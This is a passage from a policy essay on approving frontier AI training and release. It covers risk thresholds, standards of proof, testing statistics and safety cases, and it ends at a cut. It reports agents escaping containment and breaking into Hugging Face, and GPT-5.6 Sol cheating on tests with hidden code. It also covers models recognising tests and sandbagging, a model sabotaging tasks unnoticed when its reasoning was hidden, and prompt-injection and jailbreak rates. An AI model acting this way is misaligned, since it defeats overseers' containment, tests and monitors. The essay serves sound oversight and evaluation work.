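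The summer's incidents moved OpenAI some way towards this position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards what works.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

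According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the company's guidelines require someone from another team to look for holes in the documents' argument and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

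Amodei's November proposals would put more of this into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. InfoCom adds that the law could block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that slowing development was not enough.

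Hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), these levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so it could trigger a check before the run ends. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

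### The October federal practices

On 16 October the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, took part for NIST. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order now requires federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov.

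The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The same actions do not count if an attacker tricked the agent into them, an exclusion the TechRadar column criticises as a blind spot.

A company should assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and start or resume only when its senior leadership finds them acceptable. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the cybersecurity agency as saying that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The practices therefore cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which a rule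 about public release would not cover.

No outsider has to agree with the leadership, though, and a company can ignore the practices without breaking the law. They may still matter in court. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, so a hospital that sued after an escape could point to a missing risk assessment.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

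The main objection to checking a training run before it starts is that there is no model to test. Belfield accepts that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it, and he uses computing power as a substitute for that knowledge. With so little information, a regulator could stop a harmless run or allow a dangerous one. If it wrongly stopped a run, it might never find out, because there would be no model to test. Early checks would also burden research that might never lead to a product.

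Belfield argues that the burden would be limited because only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks when planning a run. That was reasonable in 2024, but his count seems to cover only complete training runs. The 2026 incidents happened in evaluations and training tasks, which a company may run far more often. Requiring separate approval for each evaluation or task would slow research considerably. Letting one assessment cover several similar runs, as the federal practices do, would help.

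The better answer to the objection is that an inspector can assess containment before anyone knows what the model can do. The inspector can check whether the test machines can reach the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether someone will respond to an alarm and can stop the run. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anyone who checked the connection could have found the mistake without knowing how good the models were at hacking.

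Developers can also find problems to fix before training starts. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security. Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

The amount of containment needed depends partly on the model, because a more capable one may find a gap that others missed. In August OpenAI said it was tightening its controls and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In September one of its agents nevertheless got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI now favours training frontier models with no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This tests the containment well against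 existing models, but a much stronger new model could still escape where they fail. Under the federal practices, companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

A sensible approval would therefore let a training run start if the containment holds against the best existing models, and would require a pause if tests during training show that the new model is more capable than they are. *Certified Safe* has a similar rule for developers that underestimate their models. A developer that fails the containment check can fix its systems and start a few weeks later, so a mistaken refusal does relatively little harm.

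Refusing a training run because of what the model might become is much harder to justify. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all. To enforce such a ban before training, a regulator would have to predict abilities that even the developer cannot predict reliably, unless the developer's plans show a forbidden purpose.

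## How safe is safe enough, and how sure must the judge be?

An approval law has to set both a risk threshold, which is the most risk a model may pose, and a standard of proof, which is how sure the regulator must be that the model poses less. A law with a strict threshold and a lax standard of proof can allow more risk than one with a looser threshold and a stricter standard. The limits of testing also restrict how much proof a law can sensibly require. Showing a very low failure rate takes millions of trials, and even those may show little about how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

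### A strict limit with weak proof

Engineers who certify machines specify both how reliable a machine must be and how confident they must be that it is that reliable. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes experiments that certify a system to a certain level of reliability "with a certain level of confidence". For example, a manufacturer might show with 95 per cent confidence that a pump fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses.

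Suppose one law limits a model's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 per year and lets the regulator approve any model that more likely than not meets the limit. Another law sets a looser limit of 1 in 1,000 but requires the regulator to be 99 per cent sure that a model meets it. Suppose a model over the limit has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe.

Under the strict limit, the regulator could approve a model with a 51 per cent chance of meeting it. The average risk is 0.51 × 0.0001 + 0.49 × 0.01, or about 1 in 200. Under the loose limit, the riskiest model that could pass has an average risk of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. The law with the stricter limit therefore allows more than four times as much average risk.

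The release rule avoids this problem because the chance of danger it uses already includes the regulator's doubt. A law could likewise cap the average risk and drop the separate standard of proof. But someone would have to calculate that average, and experts' estimates of the worst AI risks differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Four ways to state the limit

The most direct limit is on the probability of harm. In the hospital example, a law might prohibit releasing the coding model if that would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a hospital by more than one percentage point. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this kind of limit more principled than a limit on capability. Regulators can use the same scale for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a company that has committed to a number can't decide afterwards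 that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a numerical limit gives developers a reason to produce low estimates.

A limit on capability is easier to test. For example, the rule might be that the model must not complete a break-in on the replica network. But capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many attackers can use the model and how well hospitals defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving the capability limit from a probability of harm. The regulator would choose an acceptable probability, trace the ways a model could contribute to the harm, and work out how capable a model would have to be to push the probability above that level. Testers would then look for that level of capability.

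Companies have mostly not chosen a probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and every one got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. xAI's mentioned 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage but no probability. California's SB 53 also defines a catastrophe by its size without specifying an acceptable probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes testing the wording of any threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

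A law can also limit the risk that a model adds to what already exists. European transport regulators apply a version of this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. AI developers disagree about what to compare a model with. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline is dangerous because small increases in risk compound. If each model may be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth new model may be 2.6 times as risky as the original. A fixed baseline, such as the tools that attackers had on a given date, would prevent this.

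Finally, the regulator can weigh benefits against risks, as the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would. It could then approve a model that would prevent more attacks than it enables. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms are hard to quantify.

Koessler and colleagues describe a compromise from British safety regulation. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a much lower limit needs no further action. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Critics find the test vague, but it would stop the developer of the hospital model from ignoring a cheap safeguard, such as checking customers' identities, just because the model's risk was already below the upper limit.

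### The numbers in use

The table's figures for aircraft and nuclear plants come from Koessler and colleagues, and its rocket figure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules. The AI figure is a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes it from his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

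| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear plants, Britain | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Rocket launches, United States | Death or serious injury among the public | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches |
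| Advanced AI (Russell's proposal) | Human extinction | About 1 in 100 million per year |

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. Under the aircraft limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have a given kind of fatal failure about once a century on average. A chatbot service might handle a billion conversations a day, so a limit of 1 in a billion per conversation would allow an average of one disaster a day. An AI law would have to specify whether its limit applies to each model, each year or the whole industry.

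Russell chose his figure to be comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He testified that leading experts and company heads put the risk of extinction at about 25 per cent, but that a reliable estimate is very difficult because nobody understands how these systems work. No one can currently show that a highly capable system meets his extremely strict threshold. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes banning superintelligence, once put the chance of doom at 0.01 per cent, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Spread over a century, even this sceptic's guess is 1 in a million per year, a hundred times Russell's limit.

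Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. This is more practical than setting a single number for AI, because a regulator could set a looser limit for a break-in at one hospital than for a pandemic.

### How sure is sure enough?

American nuclear regulators license a plant if they have "reasonable assurance" that it won't endanger the public. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that this requires less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the regulators have refused to equate it with any percentage. California's SB 1047 would have required reasonable assurance from AI developers too, but legislators replaced this with a duty of reasonable care in August 2024.

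"Unreasonable risk" sets a threshold for how much risk is too much, but leaves open how sure anyone must be. The proposed change to the American chemicals law, for example, would have kept this threshold and lowered only the standard of proof.

Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lawyers usually take to mean a probability of guilt well over 90 per cent. The EU's Habitats Directive comes close to this standard by blocking projects while reasonable scientific doubt remains.

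#### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures from the American left and right. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

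Scientific consensus is a standard of proof, and in one respect it is harder to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a single judge can be sure while a field remains divided. Public buy-in depends on what people want rather than on evidence, so a system that every scientist considered safe would still fail if the public didn't want it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's own poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement sets no risk threshold, so scientists could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was safe.

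Even the signatories describe the statement differently. Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". In practice they may be describing the same thing, since a demand that nobody can meet is effectively a ban until someone can meet it.

### Does strict proof amount to a ban?

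Critics of requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt argue that it would effectively ban frontier AI, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. If officials enforced the rule less literally, these critics expect that developers would prove something narrow and unimportant, or file thousands of pages that only a large company could afford to write.

Ball makes a related point in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president. He argues that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark replies that regulators also want an overall figure for the risk, and that companies may reach it however they like. He cites a rule that a reactor's builder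 must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 years. Both descriptions fit aviation, where manufacturers use what they know about the parts to support the figure for the whole aircraft.

Supporters of strict proof answer that a ban is the right result as long as nobody can meet the standard. They argue that a developer that can't make a good case that its system won't kill everyone should not build it, and that the law should not relax the standard because the problem is hard. The thezvi blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* takes roughly this view of the statement, which the blogger signed. He doubts that anyone could ever "prove" a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk to be very low but not zero.

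The strength of this reply depends on the threshold and the model. A model that can't write working code can meet even the strictest standard of proof that it won't help people attack hospitals. If a system might end human life, the possible loss is so large that there is a strong case for waiting. The hospital model falls between these cases because the harm it could do is serious but limited. Refusing it until no reasonable doubt remains would also keep it from hospitals that want to find their own security flaws.

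Ball's best objection is that a ban could block the research needed to end it. He thinks researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a constrained setting, to learn whether it is safe. If he is right, a ban on development would also prohibit that work, and an exception for approved researchers might give them a monopoly. According to thezvi, Ball said that the "until proven safe" condition troubled him and that he would have kept quiet about a statement with a simple "never". A law could address part of this objection by allowing contained experiments under the kind of check on training runs that several developers now support. It would then need rules on who may run the experiments, which the statement doesn't provide.

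### The rule of three

Some thresholds are too strict for testing alone to confirm. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

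Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 clean runs on the replica hospital network. An attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 medical paper in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no harmful events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

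To show a failure rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If each trial took an hour, a thousand replica networks running continuously would need about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The aircraft limit of one in a billion would take three billion flight-hours to demonstrate, so manufacturers rely on calculation. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

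Requiring more confidence in a test result adds much less testing than requiring a lower failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI control systems, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent doubles that number, while lowering the failure rate to 0.5 per cent multiplies it by ten. A legislature that has to limit testing should therefore allow a higher failure rate before it accepts lower confidence.

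The 95 per cent figure means that a model with a higher failure rate would seldom produce such a clean test record. The regulator should not automatically be 95 per cent confident in the model, because that confidence should also depend on other evidence, such as whether similar models have failed.

### Attackers and untested conditions

The rule assumes that the trials and future uses are random draws from the same pool. But attackers search for a request that works, keep trying when one fails and share what they find. A model could handle three million ordinary requests without a failure and still fail every time someone used a particular jailbreak posted online.

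Layers of safeguards have the same weakness. If a model's training and a separate filter each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss only 1 in a million. That calculation works only if the misses are unrelated, and an attacker will look for a request that gets past both.

Published test results often don't meet the assumptions even without an attacker. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the number of attempts for Google's Gemini ranged from 5 to 30. None of these counts can directly replace *n* in the formula. A thousand runs of one task give little information about a different task, and a reported "0 per cent" may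 be rounded if the developer doesn't say how many trials it ran.

Conditions can also change after the tests. The hospital model's October update lets it keep notes and work for several days, so clean runs from April would be a poor guide to what it can do. Changed conditions can also undermine shortcuts that save trials. If a break-in takes three steps, testers might use about 400 clean runs per step to show that the model completes each less than 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three bounds gives a chance of less than one in a million after only 1,200 runs. But a skilled attacker's instructions might help the model with all three steps at once, so the real chance could be higher. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify agents on multi-step tasks, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including that results carry over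 to real use.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses statistics to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next use will reveal a type of failure that testers haven't yet seen. One clue is how many types have appeared exactly once, since a high number suggests that more remain hidden. The paper can check its method by drawing 3,000 sessions at a time from a collection of 4,961 because the whole collection is known, but a regulator has no such record of how people will use a model next year.

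*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that, for any maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety. If the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently, adding other kinds of tests may not help much. But the rate depends on what testers count as harm. In the hospital case, they could count every run that gets far into the network, which happens often enough to measure. They would then need a reason to believe that runs that get far and then stall are a good guide to how often a real attacker would complete the attack.

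## Can present tests and safety cases supply the evidence?

A developer seeking approval usually has to prove that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Present tests are poor at showing this, though they are good at showing that a model has such an ability. As models improve, developers have to rely more on safeguards, which are hard to test because attackers keep looking for new ways past them. The evidence can support some narrow claims about a release, but not a general claim that a frontier model is safe.

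### A safety case for the hospital model

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Suppose the developer wants to sell access to the coding model that sometimes gets far into a replica hospital network. The developer might claim that running the model on its own servers for a year will cause, on average, fewer than one additional successful attack on a hospital. This claim specifies a harm, a period and a form of access, so a regulator can tell what evidence would count against it.

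Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for frontier AI typically argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent the harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. For the hospital model, the arguments would look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot complete a break-in | Runs on the replica network | Testers got the model's best work out of it, and the replica resembles a real hospital |
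| Safeguards: an attacker could not get the model to help | Red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to get past the refusals and filters | Criminals are no more skilled or patient than the red team |
| Alignment: the model will not attack unless someone asks it to | Its behaviour in simulated jobs | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |

The inability argument is weak here because some runs got far into the network before they stalled. The developer therefore needs the safeguards argument, which has to hold even if the model could complete the attack. The alignment argument covers the separate danger that the model attacks outsiders without being told to, as several models did during tests in 2026.

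The developer still has to estimate the number of attacks from this evidence. Suppose 200 people a year would try to use the model against a hospital, 2 per cent of them would get past the safeguards, and 10 per cent of those attempts would succeed only because of the model. That gives 200 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.4 extra successful attacks a year, and the claim holds. If both percentages are three times as high, the result is 3.6 and the claim fails. Tests can help estimate the percentages, but not the number of attackers. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have little guidance on how to turn test results into an estimate of risk.

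### Proving that a model can't do something

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR warned in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (updated May 2026), that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models had already reached that level. In the title of METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) added that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

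The inability argument depends on tests that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every task, testers learn that it is at least that good, but not how much better it might be. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a customer who used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, work that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so this is weak evidence of typical performance. An attack on a hospital can also take weeks, so a set of day-long tasks could not show that a model was unable to carry one out.

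When tests become too easy for a model, its developer has to rely on judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the tests that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Judgement is better than nothing, but it is hard for a regulator to check.

#### Effort and tools

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Ziosi and colleagues write that a test can understate what users will get from a model if the testers allow it less computing per question, fewer attempts or weaker tools than users do. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also change the result, which makes it hard to compare models or repeat a test.

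This could explain why the testers disagreed about the hospital model. They may have given it an afternoon and ordinary software, while a criminal group could give it a month and purpose-built software. The developer can narrow the gap by hiring experts to build the best attack software they can and by letting the model run for much longer. But nobody can test the model with software that doesn't exist yet, so an inability argument should have an expiry date.

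#### What counts as a pass

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that breaks the rules. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how such attempts were detected and treated.

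When a model cheats on a test, neither way of scoring the result is satisfactory. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. But if testers count it as failure, they may give a low score to a model that has just broken into the testing software, and hacking is the skill that a regulator worried about cyberattacks on hospitals wants to measure.

Anthropic's cyber results show a milder version of the problem. Anthropic (2026) used ExploitGym, a public benchmark, to measure how often Mythos 5.1 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The published figure counts only attacks that used the intended flaw, although a criminal could use any flaw that works. Mythos 5.1 is also the judge that decides which flaw each attack used. This scoring may be accurate enough for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one is safe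 to release.

### Does the model help a person do harm?

Even an accurate test score does not show whether a model would help someone succeed at something they would otherwise fail to do. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial in which researchers compare the results of people with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically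 significant.

The comparison with the internet strengthens the trial because it addresses the objection that chatbots only repeat what anyone can look up. The trial appears to be good news, but it also shows that a high score on written biology questions can be a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

But the main result depends on about four successes in one group and five in the other. A standard 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling them. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

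The models were also out of date by the time the results came out. Developers have released several generations since, and no one has published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models. A regulator with a 30-day deadline could not run one in time. It could instead use periodic trials to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can do with a model's help, and then rely on the cheaper tests for individual models. That would work only if new models help people in much the same way as the ones in the trial. Ziosi and colleagues add that realistic tests with enough qualified people are slow and expensive, and that some are a security risk.

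### Models that recognise tests

The alignment argument needs evidence of what a model will do when nobody is testing it. Anthropic counted how often Claude Opus 4.6 said it thought it was in a test. The figure had improved since the previous model, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But further analysis suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he predicted that later versions would get better at telling the difference and mention it less.

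A model may detect that a test scenario is artificial and still behave exactly as it would for a customer. But its good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment, because a model that behaved well only under observation would get the same score.

One remedy is to measure both a model's behaviour and its ability to recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company, looked for signs that the models would sabotage safety research, and examined whether they could distinguish a test from real use. A regulator could give more weight to a model's good behaviour if the model couldn't tell the difference.

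A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This can change an approval decision. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a test catches 80 per cent of them, so a model that passes has about a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately fail at the dangerous tasks. The test catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 dangerous models pass along with 882 safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1 per cent limit that applied when the harm from a dangerous release was 99 times the benefit of a safe one.

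#### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also look for hidden intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In one kind of test, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as installing a back door in some software, and checks whether an automated monitor notices. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never completed the harmful task unnoticed when the monitor could read its reasoning, but Anthropic reports that it did so 49 per cent of the time on one test when the reasoning was hidden. The rate for the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 was 6 per cent, partly because it often declined to try.

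Anthropic points out that its monitors do read the reasoning in practice. The safety case therefore depends on the reasoning staying readable and reflecting what the model is actually doing. Neither is guaranteed, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. A regulator that accepted this kind of evidence could make readable reasoning a condition of approval. If a developer then changed its training methods and the reasoning stopped being readable, it would have to make its case again.

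### What red-teaming leaves unknown

A successful red-team attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw and shows the developer what to fix. An unsuccessful one is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the attackers weren't good enough. Red teams found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, but the government learned of a narrow one within days of the launch. Both findings can be true, so a safety case should specify the kind of attack it is meant to rule out.

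Average test results can hide the weak point an attacker would choose. One benchmark measures how often hidden instructions in a web page or email can take control of a model within 15 attempts, though a real attacker could try more. The overall rate was 1.0 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 7.1 per cent for Haiku 5.5, but Haiku's rate was 0.2 per cent when it was writing code and 24.4 per cent when it was operating a computer through the screen.

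A low attack success rate per attempt can likewise make a system look safer than it is. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 situations in which Claude Fable 5.1 was operating a computer. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07 per cent, but they were in different situations, so the attacker got through at least once in two of the 14. The rate didn't change when Anthropic switched on its additional safeguards, though with only two successes any improvement would be hard to detect.

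Safeguards also vary in how much they depend on the model's own refusals. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 61 hacking requests that break the company's rules, running each one ten times without the safeguards in its products. Opus 5.5 refused 81 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Filters would have to catch the 19 per cent that Opus 5.5 did not refuse.

Anthropic's main response is to keep most cybersecurity tasks away from the new model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company reroutes them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. This restores part of the inability argument, because an attacker whose request is rerouted gets only what Opus 4.8 can do, and people have had longer to learn that model's limits. The argument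 now depends on whether the filter detects hacking tasks, including those an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model on 22 September, is a good example of the evidence a regulator would get today.

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence |
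|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as reached | Broadly as capable as earlier models that the company treated the same way |
| Help with new kinds of these weapons | Not reached | Experts found the same disqualifying weaknesses as in Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated AI research | Not reached | 55.8 per cent on an internal engineering test, against a bar of 85 per cent |
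| Cyberattacks | No sign of new kinds of offensive ability | Internal tests, on which it at least matched Mythos 5.1 |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Low | Tests of behaviour and monitoring |

The conclusion about AI research is the best supported. The test consists of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent. Anthropic chose both the test and the threshold, but the model scored almost 30 points below it, so the conclusion would hold even with a fairly large measurement error. Anthropic also looked for signs that AI had lastingly doubled the pace of its own progress, and found none.

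The conclusion about new weapons relies more on expert opinion. Anthropic reports that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed. These are good reasons to think the model can't replace a scarce expert, but they are less reassuring about a skilled team, which would notice the errors and could supply the ideas itself.

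Anthropic wrote of the earlier Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. The company assumes that its strongest models do, instead of trying to prove otherwise, and adds matching safeguards, including real-time filters. A regulator could make the same assumption whenever a test is inconclusive. Doubt would then count against the developer, but it would lead to stricter conditions and not necessarily to a refusal.

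The safety case for cyber risks depends almost entirely on safeguards. Opus 5.5 at least matched Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, yet anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to approved users. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. The company found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and it has set its filters to block more than they probably need to while it works on reducing false alarms. The European Code requires this kind of safety margin, but it means that the filters block some legitimate work.

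In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company was right to change the estimate, but the change suggests that the earlier evidence was weaker than it had thought. In a newer test designed to tempt Opus 5.5 into crossing the limits of its test environment, the model tried to do so in 1.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low in severity, because the model only read information, stopped at stronger barriers and reported what it had done. The card's summary does not give a probability for "low", so a regulator could not compare the estimate with a numerical risk threshold.

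#### What outsiders checked

Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

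Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. But METR did not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any of the company's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. A regulator therefore could not treat METR's work as confirmation of the whole card, only as an outside check on the part that was already best supported.

METR had wider access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. Testers can examine such a version's abilities without first having to get past the safeguards.

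### What would improve the evidence

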